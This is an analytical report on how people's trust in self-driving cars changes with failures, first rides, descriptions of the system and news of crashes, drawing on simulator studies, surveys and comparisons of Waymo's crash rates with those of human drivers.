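At the start, one clean trip lowers the medium driver's estimate from 2% to 1.98%, while one failure raises it to 2.97%. The failure moves the estimate 49 times as far, but the driver expects 49 clean trips for every failure, so the two effects balance on average. The driver is not irrational to react more strongly to a failure, because failures are rarer.

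Recovery is slow for the same reason. After the failure on trip 51, the driver's estimate takes 74 trips without a failure to get back to 1.3%. In general, the estimate returns to its old level after about as many trips as the driver had expected to go between failures, so the more reliable a system seems, the longer its reputation takes to recover from one failure.

Researchers have long observed that trust falls faster than it rises. *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (2016) lists six patterns of trust distinguished by the computer scientists Catholijn Jonker and Jan Treur, including one in which trust is gained slowly and lost quickly. A driver who judged reliability just by counting trips would also show that pattern, so the pattern alone is not evidence of bias.

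Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a better test. Their model gives each success a weight *s* and each failure a weight *f*, and trust is the weighted successes divided by the weighted total. With equal weights, a failure still moves trust further than a success whenever the person already expects the system to succeed more than half the time. Unequal weights have a different effect, which does not fade with experience. If the system succeeds on a fraction *r* of its tasks, trust eventually settles at

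*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

With equal weights, this equals *r*, so the person ends up with the right answer. But suppose the system succeeds on 98% of trips and the person gives each failure two and a half times the weight of a success. Their trust then settles at about 95%, however long they use the system. That would be a real bias, as would counting one crash several times because several news outlets covered it.

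Guo and Yang fitted the model to data from 39 people who did 100 rounds of a simulated surveillance task, in which drones reported threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. Failures affected most participants' trust more than successes did. This is better evidence of bias than a sudden drop in trust, but the participants were not driving, and the model was fitted to their ratings of trust, not their estimates of how often the drones were wrong. A missed threat may do more harm than a correct report does good, so it could be sensible to give failures extra weight when deciding how much to rely on the drones, even if that is a mistake when estimating their error rate.

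People also differed a good deal in how their trust changed. Guo and Yang found some whose trust followed the model closely, "oscillators" whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers" whose trust stayed low. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), which tracked trust from one intersection to the next, some participants' trust started high and stayed high. An average trust curve may therefore describe few of the participants.

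### Why personal experience reveals little about crashes

A driver can learn within months how often they have to step in, but not how often the system would crash. If there have been no failures in *n* trips, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. This is because a system with failure rate *F* completes *n* trips without a failure with probability (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*F*.

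By this rule, 50 trips without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 6%. The driver in the example estimated a rate of 1.3% after those trips, but most of that estimate's apparent precision came from the prior.

Crashes are far rarer than the failures in that example. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety against American drivers. In 2013, those drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and, by the paper's benchmark, 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table shows the miles needed at 95% confidence.

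| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate like the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

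The top row uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to get about 275 million miles. Someone who travels 12,000 miles a year would need more than 130 years without a crash to reach even the smallest figure in the table. After one crash-free year, they could not rule out that the system crashes 130 times as often as people do.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. But Kalra and Paddock did not use that distribution for the top row, and their examples in the other two rows assume more than 40 deaths, enough for it to be a reasonable approximation. The objection matters more for a company that wants to draw conclusions from its first few fatal crashes.

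The view in "Driving to Safety" that fleets could not drive far enough is out of date, at least for the 275 million miles in the top row. The paper imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Apollo Go's cars drove about 21 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, and at that pace they would cover it in a little over three years. Eleven billion miles would still take them about 130 years. An operator can now collect useful evidence on injuries and crashes, but its passengers have to learn about it second-hand.

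### Judging by braking and takeover requests

People who can't observe a self-driving car's crash rate judge its reliability by other signs, such as how hard it brakes, whether it hesitates and how often it asks them to take over. In *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, one participant complained that an automated car's braking jolted them, and another thought it approached crosswalks too fast. Both were still among the 12 of 24 people who used the car in the first session and said their trust had grown over time. A third participant gained trust from seeing the car react to a complex situation before they could.

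Drivers may also feel less safe when a partially automated car's motion is jerkier, according to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026). This comes from an exploratory analysis of one overtaking scenario, and the researchers warn that it may not generalize.

Signs such as hard braking can be good evidence of how reliable a system is. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is poor, and that poor systems brake hard on one trip in five and good ones on one trip in ten. The chance that the system is poor rises to 33% after one trip with a hard stop, or falls to 18% after one trip without. Unlike crashes, hard stops are common enough for the driver to learn a lot from them in a few weeks.

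The driver may be wrong, however, about which systems brake hard. A cautious car might stop abruptly for every doubtful shadow and rarely hit anything, while a smoother one might detect less. Many trips would then make the driver surer of the wrong conclusion. Harsh braking directly reduces comfort, though, so a passenger who dislikes it has a good reason to avoid the car however safe it is.

Emotions may partly explain why a car's errors reduce trust. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust* (2025) reports that errors by the automation reduced trust markedly, while perceived risk had a smaller effect. How confident people felt partly explained the link between errors and trust.

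### What drivers hear before they start

A description of a system can set a person's initial belief about its reliability, and experience can then correct that belief. Matthias Beggiato tested this in a doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and the distance to the car ahead but does not steer. In a simulator, 51 people used the same system to drive the same 56-kilometre stretch of motorway three times over six weeks. One group of 17 had read an accurate description of the system, another had read one that left out its problems, and the rest had read one that added problems that never occurred.

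Trust rose steadily in the accurately informed group. It also rose in the group that had read about imaginary problems, though it started lower. In the group that had read an idealized description, trust started higher but declined through all three drives.

All three groups had the same experience, so simple counting should have made their beliefs converge. Their understanding of how the system worked did converge, but counting can't explain why trust in the group that started highest ended below that of the accurately informed group. Perhaps these drivers learned something about the cruise control and also about whoever wrote its description. In Lee and See's terms, the omissions would then have damaged trust in the system's purpose as well as its performance.

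The description also affected how drivers behaved. Beggiato gave them a visual task while they drove and recorded how much of it they completed. Drivers given an accurate description did less of the task when they met a situation the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealized description did so only after the system had failed once. Those who had read about imaginary problems began to forget them and were already less watchful on the second drive.

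Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues followed 15 new users of adaptive cruise control (ACC) on real roads in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*. The drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. Their trust grew most after the first drive, levelled off after the fifth, and never fell noticeably. By the fifth drive they had driven 185 kilometres in about three and a half hours. This pattern is what we would expect if drivers count trips, because each new trip is a smaller share of the total. But limits that the drivers had read about and never met faded from memory here too. A driver can therefore be less prepared for a rare and dangerous limit after many trips without trouble than on the day they read the manual.

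### How far trust falls after a fault

*The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) studied a simulated Level 3 car, which let drivers play a tablet game on the motorway. In the first of two experiments, 31 people rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of seven automatic overtakes. Halfway through, the car malfunctioned for 16 of them, giving a warning, slowing down and stopping at the roadside. In the second experiment, about half of the 47 participants heard before driving that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. They also experienced such a stop in practice.

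| Group | Drivers | Before the midpoint | Just after | Next rating | End of the main drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, malfunction | 16 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| Experiment 1, no malfunction | 15 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Experiment 2, malfunction, no explanation | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Experiment 2, malfunction, explained beforehand | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

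Unexplained malfunctions lowered drivers' trust by about half a point, but trust recovered most or all of that loss by the next rating. Drivers who knew why the car might stop showed no significant drop. Hearing about possible malfunctions did not significantly lower their trust before the drive either, which should reassure companies that hesitate to mention them.

However, Kraus et al. tested for a drop in trust in each group separately. A significant drop among 11 people and a nonsignificant one among 12 is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two groups. The informed drivers had also practised an emergency stop, which might have helped instead of the explanation. But everyone in the first experiment had practised one too, without hearing the reason for it, and their trust still fell, so the explanation is more likely to have helped.

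An explanation may work by letting drivers keep separate tallies of failures for different conditions. Someone who knows that glare causes the fault can count it against the system in glare and leave their estimate for other conditions almost unchanged. With a single tally, expecting more faults makes little difference to how much a new one raises the estimated failure rate. For a driver who starts at 10 failures in 100 trips, one more failure raises the estimate by 0.9 percentage points, nearly as much as for a driver who starts at 2 in 100.

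Requests to take over also lowered trust, even though a Level 3 system is supposed to make them. In the first experiment, trust recovered after the first request but not after a second one at the end, when it fell from 5.72 to 5.12 and then 5.02 among drivers who had not seen a malfunction, and from 5.99 to 5.80 and then 5.50 among those who had seen one. Kraus et al. measured trust only once more after the car resumed control, so it may have recovered later.

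*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), a simulator study, also used a Level 3 system, but its faults were more alarming. Forty people each made three 33-kilometre motorway drives and reported their current trust in the car eight times per drive. On the last drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds, near the start for half of them and later for the others. The researchers had told nobody about the system's limits.

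Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one. The difference was not significant, but with 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a gap of ten points. Among drivers with an early failure, trust recovered fully before the end of the drive, though more slowly than it had fallen. They watched the road more after the swerves, then went back to watching videos about as much as before.

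That recovery looks too fast for the counting rule, under which trust should return to its old level only after the car has gone about as far as the driver expected it to go between failures. Two swerves in one drive would fit the drivers' earlier beliefs only if they had expected one about every 15 kilometres, and few people would watch videos in a car that failed that often. The drivers may have thought the fault was temporary, or taken "at the moment" literally. They also knew that a simulator could not hurt them. On a real motorway, trust might take much longer to recover.

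Whether trust recovered probably had to do with whether the problems stopped. Ebinger and colleagues and Kraus et al. followed the faults with trouble-free driving, whereas Beggiato's idealized group, whose trust never recovered, kept meeting problems they hadn't been told about on later drives.

Ebinger and colleagues also found that trust depends on conditions. Average trust was 3.77 out of 7 on an earlier drive with heavy rain, small swerves and money at stake, compared with 5.72 on a sunny drive. Drivers took control an average of 3.3 times on the rainy drive and 1.3 times on the sunny one. Because the researchers changed all three conditions together, the drop in trust can't be attributed to the weather alone. The swerves were also evidence of poor reliability.

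Learning about one system may not change people's attitude to automation in general. In *TRUCE-AV*, Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) had 31 people take two simulated driverless trips of 11 to 12 minutes each. Their general tendency to trust automation averaged 3.24 out of 5 before the trips and 3.37 after, not a significant change. Two short trips are a weak test, though, and a few months of daily use might have more effect.

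### From the belief to the next trip

A revised belief does not always change what a person does. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) led some of their 42 participants to trust a self-driving system too much and others too little. They then showed participants 30 videos of situations in which a driver might have to take over from the system, which was right 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. The trust people reported soon matched the system's accuracy in both groups, but their behaviour still depended on whether they had started with too much or too little trust. Because the participants were watching videos, the result may not apply to people in a moving car.

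A person who stops using a system also stops learning about it. Suppose the commuter in the example will keep paying only if they expect failures on fewer than 1.5% of trips. The failure raises their estimate from 1.3% to 2.0%, so they cancel. About 50 more clean trips would bring the estimate back to 1.5%, but they will not take those trips. If the system really fails on 1% of trips, they may go on believing 2% for years. A driver who is too optimistic keeps using the system and eventually sees enough failures to correct their estimate. Beliefs that are too pessimistic can therefore outlast those that are too optimistic, even if everyone counts failures accurately. Participants in the simulator studies stayed for the clean driving that followed each fault, but an owner who switches the system off after a bad swerve may never see it.

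## Does riding in a self-driving car change people's minds?

People usually trust self-driving cars more after a smooth first ride. The gain is probably much smaller than the gap in trust between riders and non-riders in surveys, because people who choose to ride tend to be more comfortable with the cars already. Researchers have rarely checked whether the gain lasts.

### The gap between riders and everyone else

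Three American surveys have compared people who have ridden in a self-driving car with people who haven't. The largest, the TBD National Center's Transportation Heartbeat of America, covered 8,567 adults. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) reports its results. Bishop uses Pew's survey to make a similar comparison. The third, JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024), covered 773 people in five cities with robotaxis and a national sample of 3,000.

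| Survey | Had ridden | Answer counted | Riders | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batur and Pendyala | 7% | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| Bishop, for Pew | 5% | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| JD Power | – | Confident riding in a fully automated vehicle | 76% | 20% |

Pew's figures are lower partly because they leave out people who would be only somewhat comfortable riding in a driverless car. Most people who had been in one did not meet that stricter standard. Pew's sample included only about 250 of these riders, so the 40% could be off by six points or more.

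Riders can be confident in a self-driving car without thinking it drives better than a person. For its first robotaxi study, in July 2023, JD Power surveyed 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco who had ridden in a robotaxi or seen one. Nearly 60% of riders, and a similar share of non-riders, said a robotaxi drove no better than a person, according to JD Power's *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community*.

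JD Power's *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles* treats the gap as an effect of riding and describes consumers as becoming more confident "after just one ride", but the 76% and the 20% come from different people. The company scheduled a new edition for spring 2026, with Austin added and more questions about first rides, according to its *U.S. Robotaxi Experience Study*. The 2024 comparison still appears to be the latest public one.

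### Why the gap is not the effect of a ride

The gap combines the change that the ride made in the riders with the difference that would have existed if none of them had ridden. If 46% of the riders in the Heartbeat survey would have been comfortable riding alone before their first ride in a self-driving car, then the ride raised that share by 26 points, to 72%, and the other 25 points of the gap already existed. The survey can't show the true figure, because nobody questioned the riders beforehand.

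People who have ridden in self-driving cars differ from other people in age, education, income and gender. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in one, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. The share was 18.1% among people with graduate degrees and 3.1% among those with some college or an associate degree. It was 12.6% in the highest income group and 3.4% in the lowest. Men were more likely to have ridden in one than women (10.2% compared with 4.1%). Younger people, men, graduates and people with high incomes were also more comfortable with the cars in general.

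Batur and Pendyala describe past riding as the strongest predictor of comfort with self-driving cars. This may be partly because people who were already keen on the cars were more likely to ride in them. Researchers can adjust for age, income and education, but they can't easily adjust for how keen people were beforehand.

Selection could in principle explain the whole gap. About 25% of adults in the Heartbeat survey would be comfortable riding alone. If no ride had changed anyone's mind, 20% of the people who were already comfortable would have taken a ride, compared with 2.6% of the rest, a ratio of about eight. That ratio is large but not implausible, since the ratio between the two age groups above is nearly twelve.

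Riders' accounts suggest that both parts of the gap are substantial. In JD Power's 2023 study, 51% of riders said they had kept an already high level of trust during a ride, 47% had gained trust and 2% had lost it. In AAA's survey of passengers on a self-driving shuttle in Las Vegas, only 30% reported a more positive attitude after the ride, according to AZ Big Media. Both surveys rely on memory, and someone who has just enjoyed a ride may exaggerate how nervous they were before it.

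### What more rides would do to national opinion

Even if riding caused the whole gap, national opinion would change slowly. If the share of Americans who have ridden tripled from 7% to 21%, and comfort among the new riders rose by the full 51 points, national comfort would rise by about 7 points (14% of 51), from 25% to 32%. If only half the gap were causal, the rise would be about 3.6 points.

By the same arithmetic, the rides people have already taken can have raised national comfort by at most about 3.6 points, because only 7% of people have ridden. If riding caused only half of the gap in comfort between riders and non-riders, the limit is 1.8 points. This helps explain how JD Power's national confidence index could stay flat between 2024 and 2026 while robotaxis spread.

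The calculation assumes that future riders will respond as past ones did. Later riders will probably be less keen at first, which leaves more room for their opinions to improve but may also make them harder to persuade. The calculation also leaves out the effect of what riders tell other people. In the 2023 study, 81% of non-riders wanted to hear about others' experiences before riding, so one person's good ride might affect several people who haven't ridden.

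### The same people before and after a ride

Researchers in four studies questioned people before and after they rode in a self-driving car. The rides most like ordinary robotaxi trips took place in Guangzhou, China, in late 2023. For *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) recruited 30 people who had never been in a self-driving car. Each rode through city traffic for about 40 minutes in one of Pony.ai's commercial taxis, with nobody at the wheel and two researchers in the other seats.

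Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a scale from 1 to 7, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 1.13. The participants were 25 years old on average, and nothing went wrong on any ride. The study had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without riding, so part of the rise may come from answering the same questions again or politeness towards the two researchers in the car.

Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023), in *Acceptance and Trust*, found a larger change among 30 people who drove a Mercedes-Benz with the Level 3 Drive Pilot on a German motorway. Their trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 out of 7, although each driver used the system only about five times, for an average of 3.2 minutes at a time. Their sense of safety rose from 4.43 to 4.70, which was not significant. Nine drivers felt they had to keep watching the system, even though a Level 3 car allows them to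 look away. Most participants were already enthusiastic about technology.

For *Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America*, Mason, Carney and Gaspar (2022) took 85 people aged over 65 on a 90-minute trip through rural Iowa in a shuttle with a safety driver. Afterwards, the passengers trusted highly automated vehicles more, thought them more reliable and were less suspicious of them. The researchers acknowledge that people who were reluctant to ride probably did not volunteer.

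The Iowa team improved the shuttle during the study, so that it drove itself for 58% of the route in the first phase and 93% in the third. Mason and colleagues found that passengers' ratings rose no more in the third phase than in earlier ones, although a larger rise would be expected if passengers were responding to the automation. The groups may have been too small to reveal a difference. Passengers may also have been responding to a pleasant trip with a careful human driver, who drove 42% of the route in the first phase.

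Only one of these four studies included a follow-up survey long after the rides. In *An Evaluation of the Valley Metro–Waymo Automated Vehicle RideChoice Mobility on Demand*, Stopher, Magassy and colleagues (2021) studied older and disabled people in Phoenix who could hail a Waymo car for $3 between September 2019 and March 2020. Every car had a safety operator. The researchers received 51 responses before the trial, 35 as it ended and 39 about two months later.

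In all three surveys, between 70% and 80% of respondents were willing to ride without an operator, so riding with one had apparently not changed their minds. However, most were willing to begin with, and more than a quarter had been in a self-driving car before the trial. The pandemic also began as the trial ended, and it may have made a car without an operator more appealing for reasons unrelated to how the car drove.

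| Study | People and vehicle | Change in trust | Change in willingness to use | Last asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 30 first-time riders, driverless taxi | Up 0.74 on a 1–7 scale | Up 0.69 among men, no significant change among women | After the ride |
| Schwindt-Drews and colleagues | 30 drivers, Level 3 car | Up 1.28 on a 1–7 scale | Up 0.43 on a 1–7 scale | After the drive |
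| Mason and colleagues | 85 people over 65, shuttle with safety driver | Up on a 1–5 scale | Not significant after correction for multiple tests | After the ride |
| Stopher and colleagues | 35 to 51 older or disabled people, Waymo with safety operator | – | No significant change | Two months after the trial |

All three studies that measured trust found that it rose after a ride, in three countries and with three kinds of vehicle. They compared each person's trust before and after riding, so the rise can't be explained by who chose to take part. But all four studies relied on volunteers, so none can show how a ride would affect the 43% of Americans who told Pew they would be not at all comfortable in a driverless car.

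### Why trust rises more than willingness to use

One smooth trip is weak evidence about how often a car fails. Even the driver with the loose prior in the earlier example would lower their estimate only from 2.0% to 1.8%. The riders in Guangzhou and Germany may instead have learned what the ride feels like, whether the car copes with ordinary traffic and whether they can relax in it. Someone who had imagined something much worse can learn a lot about these things in 40 minutes.

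Riding in a self-driving car does less to convince people that the service is useful than that it is safe. In Phoenix, 70% of people who used Waymo strongly agreed that they felt safe in its cars, compared with 29% for the programme's usual taxis and ride-hailing cars. But only 46% strongly agreed that Waymo let them get where they needed to go, compared with 80% for the usual cars, because Waymo served a limited area. The share of all respondents who expected to use self-driving cars for most of their trips in the programme fell from 43% before the trial to 33% after it. The later survey had only about 40 respondents, so the drop could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of a rise.

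JD Power found in 2024 that riders rated their experience 8.53 out of 10 but mostly used robotaxis as a novelty. The services cost too much and covered too small an area to meet their needs. Riding also doesn't seem to affect whether people want manual control. In the Heartbeat survey, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take over if something went wrong, and people who had ridden were as likely to want this as people who hadn't.

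### What a randomised ride would show

The best way to measure the effect of a ride is to offer free rides to people chosen at random. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people, offer a random half of them a free ride and survey everyone three months later. In the group offered a ride, 40% take it, and 33% of the group, including those who didn't ride, say they would be comfortable riding alone. In the other group, nobody rides and 25% say they would be comfortable riding alone.

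The offer has raised comfort by 8 points. Only 40% of the group rode, so the average effect on those riders is 8 divided by 0.4, or 20 points, assuming the offer does nothing to people who ignore it. The researchers must also count everyone who received the offer, whether or not they rode. If they compared people who used the free ride with people who let it lapse, they would again be comparing keen people with reluctant ones.

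*When Innovation Meets Resistance*, a registered trial, was designed to give participants randomly assigned information about autonomous taxis, such as their economic gains or the threat to taxi drivers' jobs, and then a coupon for one free ride. The trial can show whether the information affects who rides, but it can't isolate the effect of the ride on attitudes, because the coupon isn't randomised and the information may change attitudes directly.

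Operators already give away enough rides to properly test whether riding changes people's minds. In Singapore, the ride-hailing company Grab has carried thousands of passengers free on automated shuttles in the Punggol district, according to The Straits Times' *The free ride on an autonomous shuttle is not the point* (2026). If a popular free service chose its first riders by lottery, researchers could compare the beliefs of the winners with those of the losers, who would have been just as eager to ride.

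### Seeing the cars without riding in them

People who have seen robotaxis but never ridden in one may also be more confident in them. In JD Power's 2024 study, 34% of non-riders who had seen a robotaxi operating where they lived were confident about riding in a fully automated vehicle, compared with 20% of the general population. But these non-riders lived in five cities that the operators had chosen, including San Francisco and Phoenix, and residents there may have been more open to the technology before the cars arrived. Some of the difference may therefore have existed already, as with the gap between riders and non-riders.

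In *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey about autonomous taxis already in service, more than 76% of respondents agreed that seeing more people use the taxis increased their trust. However, people tend to agree with statements like this, and they often misjudge what has changed their opinions.

Having robotaxis in a city does not guarantee that residents will consider them safe. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026, well after robotaxis had begun to operate there. Only 9% considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). In the past year, 5% had used a driverless ride service. The county is much larger than the area robotaxis serve, so many residents may seldom see one. The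 researchers also could not tell whether people distrusted the cars or the human drivers around them.

The same residents were more positive about safety from harassment or crime. About 23% thought driverless cars safe in this respect, compared with 17% for Uber or Lyft rides with a driver. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. By contrast, *A cross-country comparison of user experience of public autonomous transport* describes research in which passengers on a driverless shuttle bus in Finland felt safer in traffic than on an ordinary bus but less secure on board. A likely reason is that a passenger in a driverless taxi is alone, while passengers on a driverless bus are with strangers and nobody is in charge. Similarly, in the Heartbeat survey, 25% of Americans would be comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, but only 16% would be comfortable sharing one with strangers.

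A company's own survey can make local support look stronger than it is. Waymo's *Seeing is believing* counted only the answers of people who described themselves as informed about self-driving cars and favourable toward them. It reports that nearly three in four Phoenix residents supported the cars on local roads, though only 14% of respondents had been inside one. Even among these respondents, about a quarter did not support the cars.

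Researchers could measure the effect of seeing the cars by surveying people in several cities before and after robotaxis arrive in some of them. If comfort rose by 6 points in cities where a service opened and by 2 points in similar cities that did not yet have one, the arrival would account for about 4 points of the increase. Waymo's plan to add 15 American cities makes such a study possible if someone surveys residents before the cars appear.

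People may become more willing to use a self-driving service while thinking less of the company that runs it. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' overall impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 even as more of them considered using it. These figures are national, so they can't show whether the change was greatest where the cars operate.

### Bad rides

A malfunction during a ride can lower people's trust in a self-driving car and their willingness to use one. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) gave 261 people rides in a real Level 3 car on a large test track and exposed almost half of them to a malfunction. Those who experienced it trusted the car less, found it less useful and less easy to use, and were less willing to use one. This matches the simulator studies, but passengers in a moving car had more reason to take the fault seriously than people in a simulator.

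Passengers also notice faults much less serious than a breakdown. In a survey of 957 people who rode a shuttle in Neuhausen, Switzerland, most rated its comfort and safety highly, but some said sudden braking made them uncomfortable. In JD Power's 2023 study, people who thought robotaxis drove worse than humans complained of abrupt and unnecessary stops.

Rides that put people off seem to be rare. Of JD Power's riders, 47% reported gaining trust and 2% reported losing it, so the average loss would have to be more than 20 times the average gain to cancel it out. But these were early riders in two cities, most of them fond of new technology, and they may have forgiven mistakes that would alarm more reluctant passengers. People whose first ride goes badly are also unlikely to take a second, so surveys of an operator's regular customers will mostly miss them.

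## Why can one crash outweigh a good safety record?

In the American cities where researchers have compared them, Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often per mile than human drivers. Yet only 9% of people in the Los Angeles County survey considered driverless cars safe from crashes. Most people have never ridden in one and know them mainly from the news, which reports crashes but not uneventful trips. News coverage can't fully explain people's doubts, because opinion has not fallen after every famous crash, and people accept less risk from a machine than from a human driver even when told the two are equally safe.

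### How often robotaxis crash

The most independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Human drivers report only about half of their crashes, whereas robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government until the rules changed in 2025. To make the crash counts comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026, *Rise of the machines*) read the companies' descriptions of incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They counted only crashes on public roads that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including doubtful cases.

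Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles in the same areas, excluding freeways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims instead of crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on pricing insurance for self-driving cars, summarises the results. Waymo also publishes its own running comparison, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026.

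| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to the police | 68% lower |
| | | Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Claims for property damage | 88% lower |
| | | Claims for injury | 92% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% lower |
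| | | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% lower |

The last row of the table is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo leaves out crashes for which it has not yet obtained a police report, so the count may rise, but only a large rise would change the conclusion. Swiss Re also used a tougher standard, comparing Waymo with people driving recent cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

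Waymo's staff have published the method behind the company's figures in peer-reviewed papers. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. The biggest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

In many of the remaining crashes, another driver hits the robotaxi from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared types of crash using federal reports from every operator. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, hitting and being hit are equally common. This suggests that the other driver is usually at fault, although a driverless car that brakes abruptly could also contribute to such crashes.

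Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for other American robotaxis, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). These results also don't apply to Level 2 systems such as Tesla's FSD.

### Disputes over the comparison

The IIHS result depends on which crashes Teoh and colleagues judged too minor to count. They excluded 308 of the 372 crashes that Waymo's driverless cars had on public roads. Waymo would be no safer than human drivers only if about 139 of those 308 should have been counted. Some of them may belong in the count, because federal records mention police involvement in 16% of the excluded crashes across all companies. But adding back 16% of Waymo's excluded crashes would still leave its crash rate about 44% below the human one.

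The choice of human benchmark matters more, especially in San Francisco. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers there had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes, which raises its benchmark by nearly half, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The IIHS study covers a wider urban area. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90% below Waymo's benchmark but only 47% below the IIHS one. The true difference is probably between these two percentages, because the IIHS benchmark omits unreported human crashes and Waymo's count of its own crashes includes minor injuries.

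Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to be hurt, which also complicates the comparison. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent gap in how often a crash causes an injury. They can't explain why Waymo had fewer crashes overall.

However, empty miles reduce the safety benefit of each trip. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that around half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. If someone takes a robotaxi instead of driving their own car, each mile they travel may therefore require two miles of driving. At the IIHS crash rates, the switch would then reduce crashes by about 36% rather than 68%.

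The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles, though Waymo directly caused neither. In Zipper's article, the traffic researcher Matthew Raifman calculates that this is about one fatal crash per 64 million miles, which looks worse than the American average of one death per 80 million miles.

But this comparison mixes two kinds of rate. The national rate counts a fatal crash between two human drivers once but includes both cars' miles, while the rate for a single company's fleet includes only its own car's miles. A like-for-like comparison would use how often a human driver is involved in a fatal crash, which was about once every 45 million miles in the data from Teoh and colleagues. At that rate, Waymo would have had nearly three such crashes. Two crashes are too few to show that it does better or worse than human drivers.

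Phil Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, estimates that a clear comparison of deaths will take about 2 billion miles of driving. Waymo reported in June 2026 that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, Waymo would reach 2 billion miles in about eight more years, or sooner if its fleet grows.

### Opinion before and after well-known crashes

If one crash outweighs a good safety record, polls should show that confidence drops after a crash. The table gives the closest national poll results before and after four events or groups of events.

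| Event | Before | After | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car kills a pedestrian, March 2018 | 63% afraid (December 2017) | 73% afraid (April 2018) | 71% afraid (January 2019) |
| Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian, October 2023 | 68% afraid (January 2023) | 66% afraid (2024) | 61% afraid (2025) |
| Xiaomi SU7 crash, March 2025 | – | – | – |
| Waymo incidents, late 2025 and early 2026 | 25% enthusiastic (September 2025) | 32% enthusiastic (May 2026) | – |

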